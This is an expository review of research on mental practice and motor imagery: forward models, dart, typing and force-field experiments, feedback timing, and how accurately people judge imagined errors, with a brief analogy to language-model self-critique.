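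These controls provide good evidence that imagery includes a prediction of the sensation. The evidence that imagery works as strongly as real pressing is weaker. The 95% interval for the difference between them is −0.16 to 0.14 newtons, so the difference could be almost as large, in either direction, as the whole effect of about 0.19 newtons.

Kilteni and colleagues did not test learning, but they suggested that forward models might use the difference between predicted and desired outcomes as a teaching signal. This signal improves performance only if it changes the command rather than inflating the prediction. In the putting example, the golfer could remove the difference by raising the force from 7 to 8.33 or by raising the predicted distance from 1.2 m to 1.43 m per unit of force. With the second change, an imagined putt with a force of 7 would reach the hole, but the real ball would still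 stop after 7 m.

A 2018 experiment by Ingram and others, described by Rieger and colleagues, comes closer to testing learning. Over five sessions, some participants reproduced a complicated movement pattern, some imagined reproducing it, and some only watched it and counted its changes of direction. The imagery group later performed better than those who had watched but worse than those who had moved. The researchers tested performance at several speeds to measure how well people executed the movement as well as whether they remembered it. In the 2021 dissertation *Mechanisms Underlying the Learning of Skilled Movement Execution via Motor Imagery*, Ingram concluded that comparing predicted with intended consequences can improve the execution itself. However, recalling a pattern to imagine it may also fix it in memory better than counting its turns does.

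### Rival accounts of what people learn

According to Marc Jeannerod's motor simulation theory, imagining a movement and making it are the same process up to the point where the muscles would act, and repeating that process strengthens the pathways that plan the movement and turn the plan into a command. Jeannerod based this on evidence that real and imagined movements take similar amounts of time, and on overlapping brain activity in fifteen imaging studies. Hurst and Boe observe that the theory is vague about mechanism, which makes it hard to refute. Repetition also doesn't fully explain improvement, because it would strengthen a bad command as readily as a good one.

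In Glover and Baran's motor-cognitive model (2017), imagined and real movements share a planning stage. Largely automatic processes then guide a real movement, whereas an imagined one requires the person to build up the image and monitor it consciously. Glover and Baran found that counting backwards disrupted the timing of imagined reaches much more than that of real ones. They did not explain how imagery produces learning. Hurst and Boe suggest that a sufficiently detailed image could provide useful feedback for the next plan, without changing how the brain turns plans into muscle commands.

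In their 2023 review, Frank and colleagues propose that mental practice builds a "perceptual-cognitive scaffold", an organised memory of how an action should look, feel and sound. The scaffold improves movement only if the learner already links those effects to suitable motor commands, which would explain why people who could not spread their toes did not learn to by imagining it. Under emulation theory, learners also need some previous experience to make accurate predictions, so the toe result does not favour either account.

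In *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022) argue that people control actions by imagining the effects they want, which reverses the usual account of imagery and action. People know very little about which muscles they use, so they rely on learned associations between effects and motor commands to produce the movement. On this view, imagery is the same planning process with the movement held back. It usually needs no forward model, although people can use one to fill in details missing from the plan, such as exact timing. Practice makes the images of the wanted effects sharper, easier to recall and better ordered.

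Bach and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study of amputees who could still feel a missing limb. The researchers asked them either to move the limb or to imagine moving it. Trying to move it activated the brain's main motor and touch areas more strongly, while imagining produced more activity in areas further back in the brain. Imagining a movement therefore seems to differ from attempting one, even when neither produces any movement.

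Critics accept that intended effects matter but doubt that they are enough. Krüger and colleagues object that people imagine the whole course of an action and that their actual posture influences how well they imagine it. O'Shea and Bek (2024), in *The complex interplay between perception, cognition, and action*, question whether the brain's processing of effects can be separated from its motor processing.

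The following results would count against each account.

| Account | What mental practice changes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models, including emulation | The choice of command, using predicted effects | The benefit does not depend on how accurate the predictions are |
| Motor simulation | Every stage up to the muscle command | Imagery teaches just as well when the stages that produce commands are disrupted |
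| Motor-cognitive model | Probably the plan, but not the muscle command | Distraction harms physical practice as much as mental practice |
| Perceptual-cognitive scaffolding | Organised memory of the action's effects | Imagery directly changes the control of particular muscles |
| Effect-based imagery | Images of effects and their links to commands | Imagined movements show a bodily limit that the person has never perceived |

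Such results might support more than one mechanism. Hurst and Boe note that several are compatible, so a learner might use predictions to improve a plan and scaffolding to make that plan easier to recall.

### Changing the cue or the hand

Changing part of the task after practice can show what people have learned. If imagery teaches only which signal comes next, changing the signals should hurt performance but switching hands should not.

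In *Skill Acquisition via Motor Imagery Relies on Both Motor and Perceptual Learning* (2016), Ingram, Kraeutner and colleagues trained 60 people on a hidden sequence of key presses through either imagined or real practice. In the final test, some participants responded to a different kind of cue and others used the opposite hand. The researchers compared them with 42 people from earlier work who had taken the test without either change.

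Both changes reduced the advantage people had gained on the practised sequence. Changing the cue reduced it more after imagery than after physical practice, as we would expect from scaffolding. But switching hands reduced it equally after both, which is hard to explain if imagery teaches nothing about the movement itself. Ingram and colleagues concluded that imagery produces both perceptual and motor learning. However, each group had only about fifteen people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in the effect of switching hands.

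Rieger and colleagues report that imagery produces learning specific to the practised hand, but more slowly than physical practice does. They suggest this is because people who only imagine a movement can't compare its predicted effects with its actual ones.

In *Prediction processes in the acquisition of sequence representations*, Dahm and Hardwick tested this kind of learning over ten practice sessions, each with 1,200 tones that followed a hidden order. Their 125 participants pressed a key for each tone, imagined pressing it, watched an animated hand press it, watched the key change without a hand, or just listened. Everyone then took a test with real key presses. The people who had pressed or imagined pressing with the right hand showed more sequence learning with that hand than with the left. The other groups showed no significant difference between hands.

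Dahm and Hardwick suggest that imagery engaged forward models, whereas people who watched could see the result of each press and did not need to predict it. Hand position could also explain the difference. People in the imagery group rested their right fingers on the keys during practice, which may have helped them connect the sequence with particular fingers, while those who watched or listened kept their right hand on their leg. The comparison between imagining and watching an animated hand fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests.

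### Disrupting parts of the brain

The magnetic pulses that researchers used to map the piano players' brains can also alter activity in a small area. Altering that activity can show whether imagery depends on the area, which a brain scan alone cannot show.

In experiments that Frank and colleagues review, suppressing the inferior parietal lobe, which helps combine information from different senses, impaired imagery and the learning of sequences from it, but not physical performance. Suppressing the primary motor cortex, a main source of commands to the muscles, did not impair imagery. Martel and Glover found that stimulating a frontal area involved in conscious control affected imagined movements but not real ones, as the motor-cognitive model predicts.

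When researchers stimulate the primary motor cortex while someone imagines using a muscle, that muscle responds more strongly than usual. The area therefore seems to take part in imagery, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for it, which weakens the claim that imagining a movement repeats every stage of it up to the muscles.

These findings are less of a problem for forward models. Kilteni and colleagues think that the copy of the command probably comes from other motor areas and goes to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the prediction takes place. If so, a person could predict the effects of a movement even when the primary motor cortex is suppressed. Hurst and Boe regard the stimulation evidence as preliminary and call for tests of more brain areas and tasks.

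### Imagery and muscle strength

Strength training is the hardest case for the idea that imagery acts only on perception and memory. Stadler and Hermsdörfer (2024), in *Neuromuscular effects suggest that imagery engages motor components directly*, cite an experiment by Yue and Cole in which people trained to push the little finger sideways, a simple action with almost no sequence to memorise. Repeatedly imagining the effort increased maximum force by 22%, compared with 30% after real contractions.

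Other studies show that imagery affects the pathways to the muscles a person imagines using, and that the size of this effect varies with the imagined force. They also show that training can change connections in the spinal cord. Stadler and Hermsdörfer argue that imagery can therefore train motor control directly, whereas Frank and colleagues attribute the strength gains to cognitive parts of the task.

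Stadler and Hermsdörfer also recognise that strength exercises are unlike most skills. In these experiments, people repeatedly imagined using the same muscles in a simple way, whereas learning a sequence of key presses depends mostly on remembering the order. They propose that the amount of motor involvement varies with the task, which fits the evidence better than a strict division between imagery and movement. But gains in strength do not show how imagery could correct a putt, because a golfer has to match the force to the distance, while someone can learn to push harder without judging whether each push was right.

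### Ten days of throwing darts

Dart throwing, like putting, requires accurate aim. Kraeutner, McArthur and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging the effector independent nature of motor imagery*, trained 36 people for ten days. One group imagined throwing for five days and then threw real darts for five, another did the reverse, and a third threw real darts throughout. All tests used real throws, and the table shows their average distance from the target in centimetres.

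| Practice | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery, then real throws | 8.70 | 8.93 | 8.37 | 6.23 |
| Real throws, then imagery | 8.04 | 5.96 | 5.75 | 6.68 |
| Real throws throughout | 9.64 | 6.42 | 8.04 | 6.54 |

After five days of imagery, the first group's throws were slightly less scattered and their arm movements varied less, but their darts landed no closer to the target. Kraeutner and colleagues take this as evidence that people learn general features of a throw from imagery, but not the specific commands that determine where the dart lands. The change in arm movements is weak support for this, because physical practice also made them less variable.

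The researchers also concluded that imagery works better before physical practice than after it. Among people who had already practised with real darts, the average miss grew by almost a centimetre after five days of imagery. But all three groups' final averages were within half a centimetre of one another, and each imagery group had only eleven members, so the best order remains uncertain.

The finding that imagery did not improve aim is also tentative, because eleven people are too few to rule out a benefit of the usual size. In the much larger dart study described earlier, imagining throws with the weaker hand did improve performance. Once the people who had begun with imagery started throwing real darts, their average miss shrank by about 2 cm in five days, a much larger change than during imagery.

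## What physical feedback adds

When the dart throwers who had begun with imagery started throwing real darts, they both moved their arms and saw where each dart landed. Experimenters can separate the effects of moving and seeing by having people repeat a movement without seeing its result. If repetition were enough, these people would still improve.

### Drawing lines blindfolded

In a 1932 experiment by Trowbridge and Cason, blindfolded people repeatedly tried to draw a three-inch line. According to Hanover College's *Motor Learning and Knowledge of Results*, some heard nothing about the result, some heard only whether the line was correct, and some heard the direction and size of the error in eighths of an inch. *Changing the type of knowledge of results affects the learning* (2021) summarizes the early line-drawing research as showing that people who received more precise information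 did better than those who heard nothing or heard nonsense syllables. The nonsense syllables control for the effect of hearing a voice after every line, which might keep people alert or motivated but doesn't help them draw three inches unless the words carry information about the line.

*Motor Learning Fundamentals*, a chapter in the textbook Psychology of Learning, describes a similar experiment and credits it to Edward Thorndike in 1927. He counted a line as right if it was within an eighth of an inch of the target. People who heard "right" or "wrong" became much more accurate, while those who heard nothing did not improve.

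The people who heard nothing still felt their arm move. They could probably tell a long line from a short one, but they had no reliable standard for how three inches should feel, and they did not develop one by drawing more lines.

"Right" and "wrong" are also much less informative than a measured error. Someone who is trying to draw a three-inch line, draws three and a half inches, and hears "wrong" may make the next line even longer. If they hear "four eighths too long", they know to shorten the line and by how much.

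The modern version of the experiment had a less clear-cut result. Forty-eight people practised in four groups, which received no feedback, vague spoken feedback, precise spoken feedback or visual feedback. Average accuracy across the groups improved during practice. In tests the next day, the only significant difference was that the group with visual feedback did better than the group with none. With about a dozen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of spoken feedback, so it is weak evidence about which kind is best.

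### Following a robot by touch

People can also fail to improve when they have plenty of sensation to learn from. In *Force-velocity coupling limits human adaptation in physical human–robot interaction* (Edraki, Serré and colleagues, 2026), 41 people held the handle of a robot as it traced a 30 cm by 10 cm ellipse every three seconds. They had to follow the robot without pushing or dragging, so any force they put on the handle was an error.

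The difficulty lay in the robot's speed. When people draw curves, they slow down where the curve is tight, roughly according to this rule:

speed = K × (radius of curvature)^β, with β close to 1/3

On this ellipse, the radius of curvature is 27 times larger along the flat sides than at the ends. A robot that follows the human rule moves three times as fast along the sides, since the cube root of 27 is 3. Edraki and colleagues also programmed a constant speed (β = 0) and an exaggerated pattern (β = 2/3), in which the robot moves nine times as fast along the sides. In a separate experiment, people pushed against the robot least when it followed the human rule.

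Six groups of six to eight people then practised for three days. Each group used one speed pattern, and each person completed 1,440 laps in total. Three groups wore blindfolds. The other three watched a cursor travel round an ellipse on a screen, and the cursor turned green when they used little force and red when they used too much. With the two unnatural speed patterns, force fell significantly between the first and third days in the groups that could see the screen, but not in the blindfolded groups. The reported effect sizes for force along the path were 0.625 for constant speed and 0.25 for the exaggerated pattern. With the human pattern, force did not fall significantly in either group.

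The blindfolded people had external feedback in the sense used here, because they felt pressure on their hands from a real robot. Over three days, they apparently could not work out from that pressure how to change their movements. A learner can therefore perceive feedback without being able to use it, so the number of real attempts does not measure how much useful feedback a person has had.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the display helped. People who watched the screen could see both the robot's position and the cursor's colour, and the colour gave them a target that became harder every forty trials. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest improvement without vision.

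### Learning from prediction errors

Much of the research on how people use physical feedback relies on making the world behave unexpectedly. In a visual rotation, people reach for a target while watching a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand, perhaps 30° to the left. In a force field, a robot pushes the hand off course. Anwar and Khan (2013), in *Trial-by-Trial Adaptation of Movements during Mental Practice under Force Field*, used a common kind of field, which pushes at right angles to the movement and grows with its speed:

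sideways force in newtons = 12 × speed in metres per second

When a person's hand moves at half a metre per second, a robot pushes it sideways with a force of 6 newtons, about the weight of a 600-gram object. At first the hand's path bends, but it straightens with practice. If the robot then stops pushing without warning, the path bends the other way. This after-effect shows that the person had learned to expect the force and push against it. Stiffening the arm would also have straightened the path, but without leaving an after-effect.

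Sensory prediction error, the difference between what the forward model predicts and what the person senses, drives this learning. In *Motor imagery, forward models and the cerebellum*, Miall (2024) describes experiments in which people see a cursor miss the target on the same side after each reach, wherever their hand went. Their reaches gradually shift towards the other side, even though the shift has no effect on what they see. In the usual version of this "error clamp", people adapt even though the experimenter has told them beforehand that their hand does not control the cursor and asked them to ignore it.

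A simple model shows why such a signal is dangerous. Suppose people keep most of their current correction from one reach to the next and add a fraction of the error they have just seen:

next correction = retention × current correction + learning rate × displayed error

The table uses invented values: a cursor that starts 10° off target, a retention of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1. In an ordinary rotation, the displayed error is 10° minus the correction so far, while in a clamp it stays at 10°.

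| Reaches | Correction, ordinary rotation | Error displayed next | Correction, error clamp | Error displayed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0° | 9.0° | 1.0° | 10° |
| 10 | 5.4° | 4.6° | 8.0° | 10° |
| 50 | 6.7° | 3.3° | 18.5° | 10° |
| Eventual level | 6.7° | 3.3° | 20° | 10° |

The two learners are identical after one reach. The first then changes more slowly because the error shrinks as the correction grows. The second keeps changing and ends up reaching 20° away from a target they could hit at the start. Real adaptation is less regular, but the example shows why steady change doesn't prove learning. A signal can correct a learner only if it depends on what the learner did.

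### Whether imagery can drive adaptation

Imagery alone should not cause this kind of adaptation, because it provides no real sensation. Two experiments that combined imagery with force fields might seem to contradict this.

Anwar and Khan had twelve people make short reaches in eight directions. Half of them imagined each reach just before making it. The researchers fitted a model related to the one above to each person's errors and found that learning rates were 13% to 33% higher in the imagery group, depending on the direction. In one direction, the average rate was 0.224 with imagery and 0.168 without.

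But everyone who imagined a reach then made it and felt the real force, so the experiment could show at most that imagery helped people learn more from each real error. Even that is uncertain, because each group had only six people and the groups waited different lengths of time before moving. The imagery group started when scalp electrodes detected enough signs of imagery, or after three seconds, whereas the others waited for a random time between 1.5 and 3 seconds. The imagery group also had extra feedback, because the target changed colour as the electrodes picked up their brain activity.

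Gippert, Shih and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action*. When a robot pushes the hand left on some reaches and right on others, in random order, people normally cannot adapt, because what they learn from one push is wrong for the other. They can adapt if they make a different movement before each kind of push. The brain seems to treat the two movements as a sequence and store a separate correction for each sequence.

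The researchers tested whether imagining the earlier movement would be enough. Twenty people made two reaches in a row, from a cue to a middle point and then through the force field to a target. Another twenty kept their hand at the middle point, imagined the first reach and made only the second. A control group of twenty saw the same cue but neither made nor imagined the first reach. The position of the cue always matched the direction in which the force field pushed, although no participant noticed this.

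Over fifty blocks of practice, the reaches became significantly straighter in the group that made both reaches and, to a lesser extent, in the imagery group, but not in the control group. After-effects followed the same order, so the imagery group had not merely stiffened their arms. When everyone later made both reaches physically, the imagery group paused for less time between them than the control group did.

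This is good evidence that an imagined movement can partly substitute for a real one, but here it supplied only the context for learning. People learned from errors in the second reach, which was real in every group. Imagining the first reach helped them keep two corrections separate and recall the right one. Part of the benefit may have come from attention, since people had to notice the cue to imagine moving from it, while the control group could mostly ignore it.

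Miall proposes a more direct test in which people imagine reaching for a target and then see an error that always falls on the same side, as in the clamp experiments. Miall expects their imagined reaches to shift gradually, as real ones do. Afterwards, both the intended reach and its imagined result would shift if the forward model had changed, but only the intended direction would shift if just the plan had changed. Even a positive result would show only that imagery can respond to an outside signal, not that it can work without one.

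### Replacing some real attempts with imagined ones

If imagery cannot supply real errors but can help people use them, people who combine imagery with physical practice might need few real attempts. Allami and colleagues tested this in 2008 with a task in which people grasped an object and inserted it into a support as fast as they could. *To What Extent Can Motor Imagery Replace Motor Execution* (Sobierajewicz, Szarkiewicz and colleagues, 2016) describes four groups that had 240 trials each and physically performed 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of them, imagining the rest. A fifth group made 60 real attempts and spent the other 180 trials imagining objects rotating. People who imagined up to 75% of their trials ended up about as fast as those who had performed them all.

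In *Effects of task complexity or rate of motor imagery on motor learning* (Heena, Zia and colleagues, 2021), 60 real attempts plus 180 imagined ones may have worked about as well as 240 real ones. However, the study was small, and its groups already differed in speed at the start.

Heena and colleagues tried a similar task with 88 people, who imagined either 50% or 75% of their attempts. Half of them used their dominant hand and half the other hand. These are the average times in seconds:

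| Hand | Share imagined | End of practice | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dominant | 50% | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| Non-dominant | 75% | 3.24 | 2.95 |
| Dominant | 50% | 3.31 | 3.29 |
| Dominant | 75% | 3.53 | 3.36 |

The article's averages do not support its conclusion that the higher share of imagery was better. On the second day, the people who had imagined 75% of their attempts were only 0.04 seconds faster than the others, averaged over both hands. Given the group sizes and the variation between people, a difference would have to be about 0.19 seconds to be statistically significant. The article gives a test statistic (F) of 4.18 for the effect of imagery, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.17. The same calculation reproduces the article's figure for the difference between hands, so the value for imagery is probably a mistake.

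Even if the two shares of imagery worked equally well, the result is interesting because the 75% groups made only about half as many real attempts. But nobody in the study did only physical practice, so it cannot show how either mixture compares with that.

Sobierajewicz and colleagues used a more sensitive design, in which each person physically practised some sequences more often than others. Twenty-four people watched five squares light up in turn and, after a pause, saw a signal either to press the matching keys or not to. Over two days, they had to press the keys on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of trials, depending on the sequence. On the third day, everyone performed all the sequences.

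By then, people were about equally accurate on all the sequences, including those they had never physically practised. But they were significantly slower on sequences they had performed on half of the trials or fewer than on those they had performed on every trial. They were not significantly slower on sequences they had performed on 75% of trials. This agrees with the earlier evidence that imagery works best when the main difficulty is knowing what comes next. People can learn the order of five key presses without pressing anything, but they seem to need physical practice to press them quickly.

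A control group makes it doubtful that imagery caused even this much. Half of the participants were never told to imagine anything. They only held back on trials without key presses, yet they learned as much as the imagery group in both speed and accuracy. Sobierajewicz and colleagues suggest that preparing a movement may resemble imagining it, since everyone had to prepare the sequence before knowing whether to perform it. Watching and memorising the squares may also have been enough to produce the learning. With twelve people per group, the study could have missed a modest extra benefit of deliberate imagery.

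The best order of imagined and real practice is also unclear. The ten-day dart study found only tentative evidence for doing imagery first. In the piano study described earlier, five days of imagined playing had about the same effect as three days of real playing, according to Heena and colleagues, and one real session then let the imagery group catch up. Imagery may prepare people to learn quickly from real results, but the group could also have caught up because the real session produced most of the improvement by itself.

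### Giving imagery an outside signal

Researchers can also measure a person's bodily responses during imagined movement and use them as feedback. In one form of neurofeedback, they apply magnetic pulses to the motor cortex and show the person the size of each resulting muscle twitch. These twitches are usually larger during imagery, so their size gives people information about their imagery that they could not get by introspection.

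In *A Study on the Effect of Mental Practice*, Matsuda, Moriuchi and colleagues (2021) tested whether mental practice improves a real skill. Twenty-four people had to press a switch with the index finger when a moving circle reached a cross on a screen. Between two tests with real presses, they imagined 100 presses. After each imagined press, a meter showed half of them how large their twitch had been compared with its size at rest, and the researchers explained that a higher reading meant better imagery. The other half saw random values on the meter.

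Timing errors, apparently added up over twenty presses, changed as follows. One unit is a single frame of the animation, or about 33 milliseconds.

| Meter | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 42.3 | 38.9 | −3.4 |
| Random | 35.2 | 43.8 | +8.6 |

The two groups' percentage changes differed significantly, but mostly because the group with the random meter got worse. That group had started out better, so some of the change in both groups could be chance variation evening out between the two tests. The random meter may also have led people to abandon an approach that was working, because it rated their imagery as good or poor at random. The experiment had no third group that imagined the presses without a meter, so it cannot separate the benefit of true feedback from the harm of false feedback.

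The meter also could not help people correct timing errors. Someone could vividly imagine pressing the switch a tenth of a second too late and still see an excellent score. At best, this kind of signal shows whether people are imagining strongly, and they still have to rely on their own predictions to judge whether the imagined press was on time.

*TMS-Based Neurofeedback Training of Mental Finger Individuation Induces Neuroplastic Changes* (Odermatt, Schulthess-Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used a more specific signal. Sixteen people imagined moving the thumb, index finger or little finger while three bars showed each finger's muscle response. A trial succeeded only if the chosen finger responded more than it did at rest and more than the other two. After four training sessions, brain scans showed more distinct patterns for the three imagined fingers, and inhibition in the motor cortex decreased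 selectively for the finger being imagined.

People can use an outside signal to make their imagery more precise. The comparison group of sixteen had no training, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the feedback and how much from hundreds of imagined movements. Odermatt and colleagues point out, however, that in their earlier work, people given uninformative feedback did not learn to control the responses of individual fingers. The measured changes were in the brain, so they do not establish that anyone's real finger movements became more skilful.

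### Relying too much on feedback

The guidance hypothesis, as Lee, White and Carnahan describe it in *On the Role of Knowledge of Results in Motor Learning*, holds that feedback can harm learning when it guides people towards the correct movement. They perform well while they receive the feedback, but they do not learn to manage without it. A chapter in the National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) makes the more general point that methods which improve performance during training do not necessarily improve retention.

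*Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning* (Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people squeezed a cylinder and tried to hold the force at 100, then 400, then 250 grams, for ten seconds each. One group of fourteen watched their force on a screen while squeezing. A second group saw the same kind of record only after each attempt, and a third chose between the two before each attempt. Everyone practised twelve times and returned a week later for a test with no feedback.

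The people who had watched the screen while squeezing made the smallest errors during practice and the largest errors a week later. Those who could choose their feedback chose live feedback on 61% of attempts in the first block, but only 29% in the last. In a second experiment, people who chose did better a week later than people who had followed the same schedules without choosing them. This suggests part of the benefit came from choosing, perhaps because people had to think about how well they were doing.

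All of these groups had feedback on every attempt and for the same length of time, so the harm came from its timing. People who can see the force line drifting can correct it without learning how 250 grams feels in the hand. The same problem could affect the robot experiment, because Edraki and colleagues compared forces during practice, when the coloured cursor was on the screen. Their participants may have learned to follow the robot, or they may have partly learned to follow the colours.

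Similarly, people can learn less from one sense when they can rely on another. In *Stepping on Obstacles with a Sensory Substitution Device on the Lower Leg*, people learned to step onto obstacles using signals from a device on the leg. Errors per trial fell from 0.7 to 0.4 among those who practised without vision, but only from 0.6 to 0.5 among those who could see. The group without vision still had feedback about the obstacle and had more reason to learn to use it. They also made slightly more errors at the start, which left them more room to improve.

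The case for giving learners feedback less often is much less certain than the case against live guidance. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007), following an earlier review, define relative frequency as the proportion of attempts that receive feedback. Many textbooks recommend reducing it so that learners have to judge the other attempts themselves, but a 2022 meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues questions whether this helps.

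Selective feedback can also distort people's judgement. In *Judgments of learning are significantly higher following feedback*, Carter et al. (2016) gave some people feedback on their better attempts and others feedback on their worse ones. Both groups performed equally well, but those who heard about their better attempts believed they had learned more, even when they knew how the experimenters had selected the feedback.

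### How much feedback, and of what kind

People do not need to see the result of every attempt. While preparing a throwing experiment described in *Can Stephen Curry really know?*, researchers found that people who could not see their results tended to drift away from a technique that was working. They therefore hid the ball's flight and the outcome only on every other throw, so that people could regularly notice a drift and correct it. Someone who only imagines throwing has no such chance, so their technique could change a little with each imagined throw while every throw still seemed to hit the target.

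The share of attempts that must be real depends on what the person still has to learn. Someone who has seen a short sequence of key presses may need almost no real attempts to learn its order. In the grasping task, making a quarter of the attempts real may have been enough. Learning to press keys at full speed seemed to require about three-quarters, but that estimate rests on a failure to find a significant difference.

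The content of the feedback matters at least as much as the amount. The meter that measured twitches responded to the learner's imagery but could not show whether a press was late. The clamped cursor displayed an error in the right units, but that error did not depend on the reach. Useful feedback has to vary with each attempt and with the quality the learner is trying to improve. It works better if it also shows the direction of the error, and if the learner has to judge the attempt before seeing the feedback.

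In the mixing experiments, people who replaced real attempts with imagined ones lost both the physical movement and the sight of its result, so losing either could explain a slower performance. Testing a group that made all the movements but saw only some of the results would separate the two effects. Only the effect of missing results would apply to language models, which have no muscles to train.

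## Judging one's own performance: imagined errors and self-critique

Learners who cannot see the result of an attempt may still judge how it went. When the attempt is imagined, they have to compare the intended result with the predicted one, so this judgment can help only if people sometimes imagine making errors. They do, although they usually imagine smaller or fewer errors than they really make. A language model that criticises its own answers similarly has to find mistakes without an answer key.

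### Where imagined darts land

Dahm and Rieger, in *Is imagery better than reality?*, asked 20 expert dart players and 21 novices to throw 50 darts at a bullseye and to imagine throwing another 50. After each imagined throw, the players pointed to where they had imagined the dart landing. Imagined darts landed 4.6 cm from the bullseye on average and real ones 5.3 cm. The true gap is probably larger, because the analysis left out four people who imagined the same perfect result every time. Experts imagined better throws than novices, consistent with their greater skill, but their imagined throws were not significantly more realistic.

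Dahm and Rieger also measured consistency, which is how widely a player's darts scatter around their average position, and bias, which is how far that average position lies from the bullseye. Players are less likely to know these things about themselves because they show up only over many throws. The table shows how closely players' imagined figures correlated with their real ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

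| Measure | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the bullseye | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Bias | 0.65 | 0.32 (not significant) |

Dahm and Rieger conclude that people simulate the throw instead of just drawing on what they know about their skill. They also point out that imagined bias was above zero, which they would not expect if people were inventing the results. This second argument is weak because the average of fifty randomly scattered throws almost never falls exactly on the bullseye. Scatter alone would produce an apparent bias of roughly 0.5 cm for experts and 0.9 cm for novices, and the imagined figures were about 0.6 and 1.4 cm. The match in consistency is better evidence, but everyone had made at least fifteen real throws before imagining any, so they could have based the imagined scatter on what they had just seen.

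In the second experiment, 48 novices threw real darts while wearing glasses that went dark as the dart left the hand, then marked where they thought each dart had landed. Half were then allowed to look. Another 24 people only imagined throwing. Among those who really threw, the correlation between the estimated and actual positions of a person's darts was about 0.4, both horizontally and vertically. The throw itself therefore gave people some information about where each dart had gone, but their estimates accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in where the darts landed.

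These estimates were also too favourable. The darts landed 16.7 cm from the bullseye on average, but people estimated 12.2 cm. Most of this error was due to bias, because people didn't notice how far their throws were consistently off to one side, or too high or low. A typical person's darts were centred 12.9 cm from the bullseye, but their estimates were centred only 5.2 cm away. The estimates were more scattered than the real darts.

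Seeing the result after every throw helped people judge their general level but did not significantly improve their estimates of individual throws. Among those who saw their results, people who threw worse also estimated that they had thrown worse (a correlation of 0.84 for average distance). Among those who never saw them, the correlation was 0.24. The estimates of people who only imagined throwing did not differ significantly from either group's.

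### Slips in imagined typing and speech

Typing makes it easier to compare different kinds of error. Dahm and Rieger (2019), in *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing*, had 54 people copy texts as fast as possible and stop whenever they noticed a mistake. They typed with the screen visible, typed with it covered, and imagined typing with their fingers still. A planning error, such as leaving out a word, means that the typist intended to type the wrong thing. A command error, such as hitting a neighbouring key, means that the intention was right but the finger movement was wrong. These are the average numbers of errors that people reported when they could see the keyboard:

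| Typists and type of error | Screen visible | Screen covered | Imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-finger, planning | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Ten-finger, command | 13.3 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Hunt-and-peck, planning | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Hunt-and-peck, command | 14.5 | 9.4 | 2.5 |

Imagined typing is best compared with typing while the screen is covered, since people can't see the text in either case. When imagining, people reported about as many planning errors as they did with the screen covered, but far fewer command errors.

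Some of the missing command errors may never have happened. Miall notes that errors in real actions can build up at every stage, from the plan to the muscles, and that imagery leaves out the last stages. We can't tell how many of the missing errors people overlooked, because imagined typing leaves no record of keystrokes. Still, people reported more imagined errors when the task was harder. When ten-finger typists could not see the keyboard, they reported more command errors both in covered-screen typing (11.1 instead of 8.0) and in imagination (5.0 instead of 3.1).

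Silent speech may show a similar split, although researchers disagree about how sharp it is. Oppenheim (2012) describes a 2008 experiment with Dell that used tongue-twisters to produce slips in inner and spoken speech. Slips tended to form real words to a similar degree in both. People speaking aloud are also especially likely to swap similar sounds, such as "p" and "b", but this tendency was weaker in inner speech. Rieger and colleagues take this to mean that inner speech includes errors in choosing words and sounds, but not in the finer details of pronouncing them.

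In three experiments, one of which reused word lists from Oppenheim and Dell, Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011) found by contrast that people were more likely to swap similar sounds than dissimilar ones in inner speech as well. Oppenheim replied that the theory predicts a weaker effect in inner speech, so finding some effect does not refute it. The size of the difference is still disputed, but the strong claim that low-level slips are absent from inner speech looks wrong.

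### Rating an imagined movement

People can also rate an imagined attempt as a whole. In *Imagined movement accuracy is strongly associated with drivers of overt movement error*, Ingram, Hurst and colleagues (2022) had one group perform difficult movements and another imagine them. According to Rieger and colleagues, the study reused the pattern-copying task from Ingram's 2018 experiment, and participants rated their accuracy after each attempt. The imagery group's ratings were higher than the movement group's, but both fell as the patterns became faster or more complicated. In the movement group, ratings correlated with measured accuracy.

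The imagery group's ratings depended heavily on features of the movement, such as its speed, and only slightly on how vivid the image was. They also improved with repetition of familiar patterns, much as the other group's did. Ingram and colleagues see this as evidence of simulation. But most people know that hurrying makes them less accurate, so they could lower their ratings for fast patterns without simulating anything.

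Roberts, Wood and Wakefield (2020), in *Examining the equivalence between imagery and execution within the spatial domain*, asked 17 people to move a pen 24 cm to a target in 400, 600 or 800 milliseconds, or to imagine doing so and then mark where the pen had landed. Real landing points became more scattered as the movement got faster, but imagined ones did not become significantly more scattered. Researchers usually attribute the real scatter to random noise in the signals to the muscles, which grows with the force of the movement. Someone may know that a fast reach is less reliable without being able to imagine the particular random miss it would produce. However, the imagined landing points did show a trend in the expected direction, roughly half as steep as the real one, and 17 people are too few to dismiss it.

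In the same experiment, participants' imagined movements had larger errors than their real ones, an exception to the rule that people imagine themselves doing better than they would. Participants reported the imagined position by steering a cursor on a monitor, which may have added errors, whereas the dart players could point at the board.

### Why imagined performance looks too good

Rieger and colleagues offer several explanations for the missing errors. The forward model may be imprecise or leave out some aspects of the action. People may fail to monitor their errors because imagery takes up too much attention. Or they may notice the errors but ignore them because they want to do well. For example, a player might imagine a poor arm movement but still make the imagined dart hit the bullseye.

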